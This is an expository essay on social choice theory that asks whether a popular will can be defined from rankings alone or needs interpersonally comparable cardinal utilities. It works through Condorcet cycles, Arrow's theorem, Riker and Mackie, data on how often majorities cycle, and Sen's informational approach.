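# Can the will of the people be defined without comparing cardinal utilities?

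## What could "the will of the people" mean, and what information could it be built from?

The will of the people is the preference or decision that speakers attribute to a population as a whole. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and since about 1950 economists and political scientists have also approached it mathematically through social choice theory, the study of how a group's votes, preferences or judgements are combined into a single collective result. It is fairly clear what it means for one person to prefer a park to a road, but much less clear what it means for a town to do so. Some theorists hold that a town's preference has a definite meaning only if there are facts about how strongly each resident wants each option, and some way of comparing those strengths between residents.

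Article 21 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) makes the will of the people "the basis of the authority of government" and requires that it be expressed in periodic elections. Union negotiators and the chairs of residents' associations make the same kind of claim on a smaller scale when they report what their members want. Populists of the left and right appeal to the will of the people against each other, according to Econlib's *What Is Populism*, and the political scientist William Riker thought both sides were mistaken because he believed no such will exists. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, describes the populist as someone who thinks an election outcome is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. Anyone who thinks this needs a way to get from facts about individual citizens to a fact about all of them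 together.

### Three things the phrase can name

Someone who says that the people prefer the park may mean that it stands higher in a collective ranking, an ordering of the options from better to worse that belongs to the group as a whole and depends on its members' preferences. The same words can also mean that the town held a vote and the park won. Ingham maintains that these are different claims, and the way people talk supports this. Many democratic theorists believe in fair voting rules but reject all talk of a popular will, while some populists described by the political scientist Jan-Werner Müller appeal to the people's supposed will against actual election results. Neither position would make sense if the two claims meant the same thing.

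The winner under a voting procedure can differ from the option the group prefers, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows. Suppose 34% of voters rank three options x, y, z from best to worst, 33% rank them y, z, x, and 33% rank them z, y, x. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins, x wins. Yet 66% of voters prefer y to x, and 67% prefer y to z, so on a natural reading of what the group prefers, y comes first. Voting procedures also work on ballots, which need not match voters' preferences. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out, so the count did not record their first choice.

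A third, older sense appears in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). The chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* (Standard Ebooks edition) separates the general will, which looks only to the common interest, from the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills". Williams's commentary *Book II* (2014) links this distinction to Rousseau's idea of sovereignty, in which the people are sovereign only insofar as their will corresponds to the general will. Here the popular will is a shared judgement about the common good. A voter who thinks a library is best for the town could be mistaken, whereas a voter who wants one as a quiet place to read has only a preference, which can't be mistaken. Rousseau accepted that the people can be wrong, writing that it "is never corrupted, but it is often deceived".

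The claim that a popular will needs comparable strengths of preference concerns the first sense, the collective ranking. What would we have to know about each person to work out such a ranking?

### Rankings, and a town whose majorities cycle

The least one could know is each person's ordinal preference, which ranks the options from best to worst without showing how much better one is than another. The standard theory requires this ranking to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

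An aggregation rule is a function that turns everyone's preferences or utilities into one collective ranking or choice. It gives exactly one output for every admissible combination of individual inputs, and two procedures that always give the same outputs count as the same rule. If a group's members can produce k different combinations of votes and the group can reach l different results, there are l to the power k possible rules. For example, three people who each vote for one of two options can produce eight combinations. If the group can declare either option the winner or call a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are silly, such as the rule that the option with fewer votes wins. The popular will, in the ranking sense, would be the output of the right rule, and the difficulty is to justify treating any particular rule as the right one.

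The natural way to define the will of the people is to take the options two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Suppose a town has one vacant plot, which could become a park (A), a library (B) or a road (C). The residents fall into three equal groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences.

- Group 1 ranks the park first, the library second and the road last.
- Group 2 ranks the library first, the road second and the park last.
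- Group 3 ranks the road first, the park second and the library last.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the park to the library, groups 1 and 2 prefer the library to the road, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the road to the park. Each majority is two thirds of the town. This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the discovery in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings under the heading "The Will of the People?".

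Every resident of the town ranks the options coherently from best to worst, but the majority preferences form a cycle with no top or bottom. Whatever the council builds, two thirds of the residents would have preferred one particular alternative. If the council decides by successive votes, the person who sets their order can settle the outcome. If the first vote is park against library, the park wins and then loses to the road. If it is library against road, the park wins in the end, and if it is road against park, the library does. Each of the three options can therefore win the final vote with a two-thirds majority.

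The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's preferences from their rankings alone, including majority voting, can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking demands at once.

### Strength of preference, and comparing it between people

The rankings leave something out that most people would want to know about the town. Group 1 likes the library almost as much as the park. Group 2 cares little for either the road or the park. Numbers can carry this further information:

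| | Park (A) | Library (B) | Road (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Group 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

However, any ranking can be given numbers, with larger numbers for better options. If those numbers represent only the order, they are not measurements, and arithmetic on them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with averages. In its example, one pair of options has the numbers 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four options, so the new numbers represent the same ranking, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

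Cardinal utilities are numbers assigned to a person's options so that the differences between the numbers are meaningful for that person. If group 1's numbers are cardinal, then for its members the library lies four fifths of the way up from the road to the park. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the usual method for finding such numbers in 1944, following an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey's from 1926. In their method, a member of group 1 chooses between the library for certain and a lottery that yields the park with probability p and the road with probability 1 − p. The person prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and the library when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between, say 0.8. If the road is assigned 0 and the park 1, and the person values a lottery at the average of its prizes weighted by their probabilities, then the library is worth 0.8 ×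 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The same question would yield 0.3 for group 2's middle option, the road, and 0.4 for group 3's, the park.

A cardinal utility inferred in this way from a person's choices between lotteries is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply group 1's numbers by 4 and add 1, the park gets 5, the library 4.2 and the road 1. The library is still four fifths of the way from the road to the park, and the new numbers represent the same choices between lotteries. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The person's choices therefore determine the utilities except for their zero and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

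This freedom matters as soon as there is more than one person. An interpersonal comparison relates one person's utility to another's, and there are two main kinds. A level comparison concerns how well off two people are. For example, a resident of group 1 with the library is at least as well off as a resident of group 3 with the park. This has the form Wᵢ(x) ≥ Wⱼ(y), where Wᵢ(x) is person i's utility from option x. A unit comparison concerns how much two people gain or lose. For example, if the town builds the library instead of the road, a resident of group 3 loses twice as much as a resident of group 2 gains. This kind of comparison gives a value to the ratio of Wᵢ(x₁) − Wᵢ(y₁) to Wⱼ(x₂) − Wⱼ(y₂).

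Lotteries by themselves support neither kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order as places for a holiday, with Cardiff at the top, and accept exactly the same gambles among them. One may love Cardiff and be miserable in Amsterdam, while the other thinks all three are rather poor and Cardiff is the least bad. Their choices are identical, and so are their utility numbers once both scales run from 0 to 1. The matching 0s and 1s in the table above are therefore no evidence that the three groups care equally about the plot.

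If the numbers in the table are nevertheless on one common scale, the town can add them up. The library scores 0.8 + 1 + 0 = 1.8, the park 1.4 and the road 1.3, which gives a ranking instead of a cycle. The sum does not need comparisons of utility levels between people, because shifting the zero of one person's scale adds the same amount to every option's total and leaves their order unchanged. But the units matter. Doubling group 3's numbers, which fits its members' choices between gambles equally well, gives the road 2.3 against 1.8 each for the library and the park. Any factor above 1.5 puts the road first.

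### The argument, and the objection to it

With these terms in place, the case for cardinal utilities runs as follows.

1. The will of the people, if there is one, is a collective ranking of the options that depends on what the individual people want.
2. Individual rankings do not suffice to determine such a collective ranking.
3. So it must depend also on how strongly each person prefers one option to another, which is to say on cardinal utilities.
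4. Strengths of preference can settle a conflict between people only if there are comparisons between one person's strengths and another's.
5. Therefore a popular will can be defined only by means of interpersonally comparable cardinal utilities.

The town's cycle illustrates the second step, and its road, which wins or loses depending on the units used for group 3, illustrates the fourth. These examples do not prove either step, and the second in particular depends on what one requires of a collective ranking.

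Macías argues in *Arrow theorem is an artifact of ordinal preferences* that Arrow's result shows only that rankings "are not expressive enough", and that people must be able to register the intensity of their preferences. Macías credits this reading to a dissenting tradition in the literature. Macías also has a moral motive. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* starts from the complaint that 51% of the people can oppress the rest, and rankings cannot show that the majority would only mildly like something the minority dreads. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey make a related point about choices between two options, where no cycle can arise. If people's stakes differ, the rule that yields the greatest total utility weights each vote in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, and simple majority rule maximizes total utility only when the stakes are equal.

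Ordinary people also seem to consider how strongly others hold their preferences. The experiment in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, asked subjects how a group should combine its members' rankings. Few followed majority rule, and many chose rules that favour compromise. The subjects saw only rankings, so they treated the ranks as clues to cardinal utility and considered who would sacrifice more. This is good evidence of how people understand "the will of the people", but it doesn't show that their guesses about other people's utilities are right, or even could be.

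The standard objection is that nobody has these numbers. Ballots collect a mark or at most a ranking. No electoral office asks each citizen to choose between hypothetical lotteries, and if one did, the answers would still put each citizen's utilities on a separate scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. Asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate, since the residents of group 3 get their road if they all report double their true numbers and everyone else is honest. Macías concedes the main point, that we cannot know which person is more sensitive, so a sum of raw utilities depends on what Macías calls "the deepest unobservable", and any comparison between people has to be a political decision.

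Arrow went further, writing that it "seems to make no sense" to add one individual's utility to another's, and that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning at all. If comparisons have a meaning but can't be made, the five steps leave the town with a will that nobody can report. If they have no meaning, the same steps lead to Riker's conclusion, and there is no will to report.

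## Why are rankings alone said to be too little?

The claim that individual rankings are not enough to produce a collective one rests mostly on Arrow's theorem of 1951. Condorcet and the writers who followed him studied the faults of particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed properties that any method ought to have and proved that no method has all of them when there are three or more options. He called this the "general possibility" theorem, but it is usually called an impossibility theorem.

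### Arrow's conditions

Let X be the set of options, and number the people from 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y if person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y if i strictly prefers x. A profile is a full list of everyone's rankings, R₁ to Rₙ. An aggregation rule f takes each profile to a collective relation R, and P is the strict part of R, so x P y means that the group prefers x to y outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

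- Unrestricted domain: f gives a result for every profile of complete and transitive rankings, with ties allowed. One person can rank three options in 13 ways, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and f must cover them all.
- Social ordering: for every profile, R is complete (x R y or y R x) and transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z).
- Pareto condition: if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
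- Independence condition: take two profiles with collective results R and R*. If every person ranks x and y in the same way in both, then x R y exactly when x R* y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person i such that, in every profile and for every x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it violates when the town chooses between a park, a library and a road.

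The independence condition bears most directly on strength of preference, because it stops f from using a possible clue to how much people care. People who put the library between the park and the road may care more about that pair than people who rank the two next to each other. Suppose that group 1 in the town moved the library from second place to the top, while group 2 switched to road, park, library and group 3 to library, road, park. Group 1 would still prefer the park to the road, and the other two groups would still prefer the road to the park. The collective ranking of park and road would therefore have to stay the same, even though group 1 no longer puts the library between them. Theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable to rule out such clues.

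### The proof

The proof is about groups of people who can determine the social preference. A group G is decisive for x over y if x P y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. G is barely decisive for x over y if x P y when all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x.

If G is barely decisive over a single pair, it is decisive over all pairs. Suppose G is barely decisive for x over y, and take a third option z. Let the members of G rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z, with x and z in either order. Then x P y because G is barely decisive, and y P z by the Pareto condition because everyone prefers y to z. Transitivity gives x P z. By the independence condition, society's ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two, and we assumed only that the members of G prefer x to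 z. So G is decisive for x over z.

A similar profile shows that G is decisive for z over y. This time the members of G rank z above x and x above y, and everyone outside G ranks both z and y above x. The Pareto condition gives z P x, the assumption about G gives x P y, and so z P y. The same two steps then extend the result to the remaining pairs. Because G is decisive for x over z, it is decisive for y over z, and therefore for y over x. Because it is decisive for z over y, it is also decisive for z over x. G is now decisive for all six ordered pairs of the three options, and we can add any further options one at a time.

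The remaining step is to show that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive over every pair. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G and H. Let G rank the park first, then the library, then the road. Let H rank library, road, park, and let everyone else rank road, park, library. These are the town's three rankings. G and H are decisive together, and all their members prefer the library to the road, so the library is collectively above the road. The park is either collectively above the road or it is not.

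- If it is, then G alone has prevailed, since everyone outside G prefers the road to the park. So G is barely decisive over this pair, and therefore decisive over all pairs.
- If it is not, then the road is at least as good as the park. Since the library is above the road, the library is also above the park. Only the members of H have that preference, so H is decisive over all pairs.

In both cases a smaller group is decisive. We repeat the split until one person remains, and that person is a dictator. The problem behind the town's cycle therefore extends beyond majority voting. Any rule that meets the other conditions has to resolve the town's rankings by giving one of the blocs its way on every pair of options.

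One might ask for less than a full collective ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred to groups a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen found that some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions if strict preference has to be transitive but indifference does not. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule has a set of oligarchs. The group prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any of them strictly prefers y. If we avoid favouritism by making everyone an oligarch, each resident has a veto, and the town hardly ever prefers one option to another.

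### Riker's case against populism

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used these results to argue against a theory of democracy he called populism. He defined it as the ideal that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy" (quoted by Econlib). That ideal presupposes that the people want something, and Riker argued that we cannot learn what that is from election results. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) lists his grounds. Majorities can cycle, and then whoever controls the order of votes can control the outcome. Voters can always misreport their preferences to get a better result. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, and no argument singles out one rule as the fair one. We therefore can't infer from a result what the voters wanted, and even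 if a result did reflect their wishes, we couldn't know that it did.

Riker still gave elections a smaller role, letting voters remove officials. He thought a decision to remove someone was neither correct nor incorrect, but that the threat of removal protected liberty. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013) reprints, he says the main defence against populist excess is the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century. He also hoped that citizens would learn some social choice theory, and expected this to take generations.

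The same rankings can produce different winners under different voting rules. In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Bob Kiss won. Kurt Wright would have won under plurality voting, but majorities preferred a third candidate, Andy Montroll, to each of the others (Todd and Volić 2026, *BallotRank*). Similarly, in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich was eliminated first and Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin, although majorities preferred Begich to each of them.

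These cases support Riker's claim that a result is a poor guide to the popular will. They don't support his stronger claim that there is no such will, because in both places the rankings yield a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom majorities prefer to every rival. To support the stronger claim, Riker needed cycles, and he looked for them in history. One alleged case is the 1846 vote in the US House of Representatives on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico.

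### How often majorities cycle

The political theorist Gerry Mackie attacked this history at length in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Mackie argued that nobody has demonstrated a cycle in an actual legislature, and that cycles among mass voters are absent or trivial. According to Mackie, many theorists expected otherwise because for years they estimated the frequency of cycles by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Under that assumption, with three voters and three options, 12 of the 6³ = 216 combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. With three options, the figure rises towards 8.8% as the number of voters grows. With 25 voters and ten options, it is nearly a half.

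However, this assumption makes the majorities as close to even as possible, so chance settles each of them. If opinion leans slightly one way, the lean outweighs chance variation in a large electorate. Mackie concludes that the slightest departure from equal likelihood makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows. This is a little too strong, because a population that leans towards the town's three rankings will produce cycles more reliably as it grows. Mackie's argument must also assume that real opinion does not lean that way. Mackie believes this because people live in the same world and share a basic nature, so their rankings of things like peace and prosperity will tend to agree.

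Evidence on how often majority cycles occur used to be thin. One tally of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or about 9%, though researchers may be more likely to write up an election that has a cycle. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, surveyed studies whose verdicts on the paradox ranged from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". Much better data have appeared since.

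Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys that followed 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents had rated how much they liked each of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options pair by pair. They found no cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. To allow for sampling error, they redrew each sample 10,000 times, and in 198 of the parliamentary elections none of the redrawn samples had a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared once they weighted the respondents to match how the country had voted. They also found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets of three options.

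Even close races rarely produced cycles. In the Dutch sample for 2017, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD led GroenLinks, the green party, by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would make a cycle. The simplest way for that to happen in a redrawn sample is to add people who rank GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66, but only about 5% of respondents held that ranking, and few people put the centrist party last. This rough agreement about which party stands between the others, a loose form of what theorists call single-peaked preferences, seems to prevent cycles.

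Ballot data suggest the same conclusion. Todd and Volić collected elections in which voters ranked the candidates and counted how many had a Condorcet winner. Their collection also includes many polls from a free online service.

| Rankings | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
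| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

This makes 16 of the 1,936 real elections, or 0.8%, and two of the Scottish cases involve ties. The two American cases are true cycles, with small margins. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a race for the Oakland school board in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. About 10,000 people voted in the Minneapolis race, and there would have been no cycle if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had switched sides.

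By contrast, about 26% of the online polls have no Condorcet winner. These polls are small and often have many options. Those with a winner average 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier batch of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. What is being ranked also matters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixed collection that includes sports and city rankings. Of the whole collection, 86% have a Condorcet winner and another 8% have an option that ties with some rivals and loses to none, so about 6% contain a cycle at the top. Among the city rankings alone, 35% contain such a cycle.

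All the public elections in these counts are contests between candidates or parties, which tend to line up from left to right, unlike choices about how to divide something. Suppose that a council has 100 to share among three districts, and the residents of each care only about their own share. A split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which districts 1 and 3 both prefer. That loses to 0, 45 and 55, which districts 2 and 3 prefer, and which loses to 50, 50 and 0. Every division loses to some other. Mackie accepts that majority voting is unstable for pure division, but notes that some legislatures settle such questions with a broad coalition in which everyone gets something, perhaps out of a concern for fairness. Mackie adds that on questions with a political centre, any cycling stays among centrist options. In laboratory votes, a theory that outcomes fall within a central region correctly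 predicted 93% of them.

So Mackie is more convincing than Riker about actual democracies. A commentator on Econlib similarly complains that Riker took almost no interest in public opinion research, and asks whether anyone seriously doubts that the minimum wage is popular. Most large electorates have a majority ranking of the options that usually reach a ballot, and we can often find out what it is.

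### Possible electorates

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, judged Mackie's book a powerful attack on Riker's evidence but less convincing on Riker's theory. Ingham defends a version of Riker's theoretical claim that would hold even if majority preferences had never cycled. The argument is directed against the populist principle of legitimacy, which Ingham restates as the claim that an outcome is legitimate only if the people consider no other feasible outcome better. Anyone who accepts this principle also accepts claims about hypothetical elections, for example that the actual winner's victory would have been illegitimate if the people had preferred the losing candidate. The principle therefore needs a definition of the popular will that works in possible cases as well as actual ones.

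Ingham then describes an election between A on the left, B in the centre and C on the right. The candidates are decent and campaign honestly, the voters are well informed and have discussed the issues in good faith, everyone votes sincerely, and the officials count the ballots accurately. B wins, but the voters' rankings divide into thirds like the town's, so majorities cycle. If the people's preference is the majority's, B's victory is illegitimate, and A's or C's would have been too. Ingham finds this absurd because nobody has done anything wrong and no institution has failed, so at least one possible result must be legitimate.

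Ingham argues that such an election can't be dismissed as unlikely, because philosophers often test principles against unlikely cases, and an electorate made up entirely of model citizens is unlikely too. Voters who put the centrist last are unusual, but surveys do find them. In a large electorate, somebody probably holds each possible ranking of a few candidates. If discussion changed only how many people held each ranking, any profile of rankings could result, and it would be odd for a principle of legitimacy to apply before the discussion but not after it.

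A populist might give up the majority definition and look for a better one. By Arrow's theorem, any definition that works from rankings and meets the other conditions will sometimes give the people intransitive preferences. That alone does not settle the matter, as Ingham acknowledges, because there can be a best option even when the ranking as a whole is intransitive. Ingham therefore turns to a related result about supermajorities. Suppose that a definition treats all citizens alike and all options alike, that extra support never hurts an option, and that whether x ranks above y depends only on who strictly prefers x to y. Then it must be a q-rule, on which the people prefer x to y if at least q of the n citizens do. For any q smaller than n, some profile produces a cycle among k options whenever

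k ≥ 1 / (1 − q/n).

The citizens can be divided into k groups of at most n − q people each exactly when k(n − q) ≥ n, which is the same inequality rearranged. Suppose the first group ranks the options A, B, C and so on, and each later group starts one option further along and puts the options it has skipped at the bottom. Then all the groups but one prefer A to B, all but one prefer B to C, and so on round to the last option, which all but one prefer to A. Each of these majorities has at least q members.

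The formula gives three options for a two-thirds rule, and the profile is the same as the town's. For a three-quarters rule it gives 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. Four equal groups with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC produce a cycle in which three quarters of the people support every step. A cycle needs more options when the threshold is higher. Everyone with a transitive ranking must disagree with at least one step of any cycle, and at most n − q people can disagree with each step, so a cycle is impossible with fewer options than the formula gives. A three-quarters rule never cycles with three options, and a nine-tenths rule can cycle only with ten or more. But any threshold short of unanimity can produce a cycle if there are enough options, and Ingham's story about model citizens can be retold with that many candidates.

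I think Ingham is right that the rarity of cycles is no defence of a definition. Nobody would accept a definition of "heavier than" that gave contradictory answers for objects that happen not to exist. But the principle that the story refutes is demanding, since it counts an outcome as legitimate only if it expresses the popular will. A more modest populist could say that the outcome must respect the people's will when they have one, and that when majorities cycle they have none and a fair procedure is enough. Ingham considers the idea that the people sometimes lack a will, and replies that no outcome would then express it, so none would be legitimate. This is an objection to the original principle but not to the modest one, under which an outcome can be legitimate without a popular will, just as an employee who must follow the manager's instructions does nothing wrong on a day when the manager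 gives none.

The modest populist needs only rankings. On this view, the people want an option if majorities prefer it to each alternative. That definition gives an answer in 1,920 of the 1,936 ranked-ballot elections that Todd and Volić examined, but not in the examples of the town and the division of money among three districts. Arrow's theorem and the supermajority result thus show that no definition built from rankings alone can meet Arrow's conditions and cover every case. The argument for cardinal utilities needs the stronger demand that the people always have a collective ranking, and someone who thinks a population can be undecided has a reason to reject that demand.

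Ingham leaves two ways to satisfy the demand in full. One is to drop a condition. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking, never cycles, but it breaks the independence condition. Ingham doubts that a collective ranking of x and y deserves to be called the people's preference between them if it can change while nobody's view of x and y does. The other way is to use more than rankings. In a footnote, Ingham tells readers who believe that the popular will depends on anything further to reject the argument's first assumption, since Arrow's result need not hold for rules that use richer information. If the town's utilities really are on one scale, adding them up gives a collective ranking despite the cycle.

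## Which is missing, strength of preference or comparison between people?

The argument for cardinal utilities is that rankings leave out strength of preference and a way to compare it between people. Amartya Sen published a method in 1970 that separates the two. Under Arrow's conditions, adding comparisons between people is enough to escape his impossibility result, even without strength of preference, but adding only strength of preference does not help.

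### Sen's test

Sen starts from a utility profile, which gives a number Wᵢ(x) for each person i and each option x. Some differences between profiles reflect only the choice of scale, so we have to state which rescalings are allowed, meaning that they leave the facts unchanged. If an allowed rescaling turns one profile into another, the two carry the same information, and an aggregation rule must give them the same collective ranking. A comparison between people is meaningful if it stays true under every allowed rescaling.

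The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases. In the formulas below, W′ᵢ is person i's new utility, φ is any increasing function, and a is positive. A subscript i on φ, a or b means it can differ from person to person.

| What the numbers carry | Allowed rescaling | Rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | W′ᵢ = φᵢ(Wᵢ) | none |
| Cardinal, no comparison | W′ᵢ = aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ | none |
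| Ordinal, comparable levels | W′ᵢ = φ(Wᵢ) | maximin (rank by the worst-off person) |
| Cardinal, comparable units | W′ᵢ = aWᵢ + bᵢ | sum of utilities |
| Ordinal, shared zero | W′ᵢ = φᵢ(Wᵢ), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | head count of people below zero |

Arrow's conditions carry over to utilities with one adjustment. The independence condition now requires that if everyone's utilities for x and y are the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same too. This is less restrictive than Arrow's version because the rule may use the utilities for x and y as well as their order, but it still may not use anyone's utility for a third option.

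### Strength without comparison

Without comparison between people, cardinal utilities give the rule no more usable information than rankings do if it must satisfy the independence condition. Group 1 in the town puts the library four fifths of the way from the road to the park, which a ranking can't record. But under the independence condition, the rule can't use the park's utility when it ranks the library against the road, and a cardinal scale for only two options gives only their order. A member of group 1 has 0.8 for the library and 0 for the road. Multiplying by 1.25 and adding 99 gives 100 and 99, which looks like a faint preference. Multiplying the original numbers by 1,000 gives 800 and 0, which looks like a strong one. Both rescalings are legitimate, so the rule has to treat the two pairs of numbers alike.

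Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, turn this into a short proof. Suppose that a person's utilities for x and y are u and v, and that some increasing function φ takes them to φ(u) and φ(v). A straight line can do the same job at those two points. Its slope is

a = (φ(v) − φ(u)) / (v − u),

which is positive because φ is increasing, and its intercept is b = φ(u) − a·u. (If u and v are equal, we take a = 1.) So whatever an ordinal rescaling does to a pair of options, some cardinal rescaling does too, and a rule that disregards all cardinal rescalings must also disregard all ordinal ones. That puts us back in Arrow's setting, with Arrow's result.

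The proof needs the independence condition. The zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 before adding up the scores, breaks that condition because it takes into account where each person places the library between the road and the park.

If the council anyway adds up the three groups' cardinal utilities given earlier, the library has the highest total. But the units are arbitrary, so the council could also multiply some groups' numbers by four, with the results shown in the table.

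| Multipliers for groups 1, 2 and 3 | Park | Library | Road | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | library, park, road |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | park, library, road |
| 1, 4, 1 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 | library, road, park |
| 1, 1, 4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.3 | road, park, library |
| 4, 1, 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | park, road, library |
| 1, 4, 4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | road, library, park |

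All six possible rankings of the three options appear. Each person's preferences over the options, and over lotteries among them, are the same in every row, and nothing in the cardinal utilities favours one row over another. The choice of multipliers determines the ranking, and choosing them means comparing units of utility between people.

### Comparison without strength

Now suppose that we know nothing about strength of preference but can compare how well off any two residents are under any options. We may then stretch or squeeze the numbers however we like, as long as we do the same to everyone's.

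Maximin ranks options by the utility level of the person worst off under each. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility never changes who is worst off or which of two minimums is higher, so maximin uses only this kind of information. It also meets all of Arrow's conditions. It is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which he applied to what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than to utility.

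If we read the town's original numbers as levels, each option leaves one group at 0, so all three tie under maximin. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, who are at 0.8 with the library, 0.4 with the park and 0.3 with the road. Leximin therefore ranks the library first. Squaring everybody's numbers turns these into 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09 but doesn't change their order.

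Facts about levels are independent of facts about units. Suppose the members of group 1 are comfortable whatever the council builds, and we add 1 to all their numbers to reflect this. The library still has the highest sum, at 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the park and 2.3 for the road. But the road now wins under maximin, because it leaves nobody below 0.3, while the park and the library each leave a group at 0.

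The third step of the argument for cardinal utilities is therefore false as it stands. Even if rankings give too little information, we don't necessarily need strengths of preference, because comparable levels of utility will also do. But comparable levels allow only a narrow family of rules. Blackorby and Bossert survey a result about rules that use only this information, treat everyone alike, rank x above y whenever everyone is better off with x, and never let tiny changes in utility cause a jump. Such a rule must rank options by the utility level of whoever occupies one fixed position, such as the worst off, the median or the best off. It doesn't count how many people gain or add up their gains.

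Maximin is hard to accept as an account of what the people want. Suppose the same resident is worst off under both the park and the road, but does slightly better with the road. Maximin then puts the road first, even if ten thousand others would much rather have the park. Choosing the road may be just, but a council that announced that the town wanted it would be misreporting its residents' preferences.

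A shared zero allows even less comparison between people. Suppose everyone has a line between acceptable and unacceptable options, and the line means the same thing for all of them. The head-count rule ranks x above y if x leaves fewer people below the line. When the counts are equal, it follows the ranking of one person chosen in advance. Without this tie-breaker, x and y could tie even though everyone preferred x, which would violate the Pareto condition. If the line falls at 0.35 for everyone in the town, the road leaves groups 1 and 2 below it, the park leaves group 2 and the library leaves group 3. The chosen person then decides between the park and the library. Someone who only breaks ties is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, so the rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, but few people would want to define the will of the people this way.

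Anyone who wants both the number of people and the size of their gains to count needs units of utility that are comparable between people. Comparable units are enough for adding utilities, because multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to one person's utilities, doesn't change which option has the higher total.

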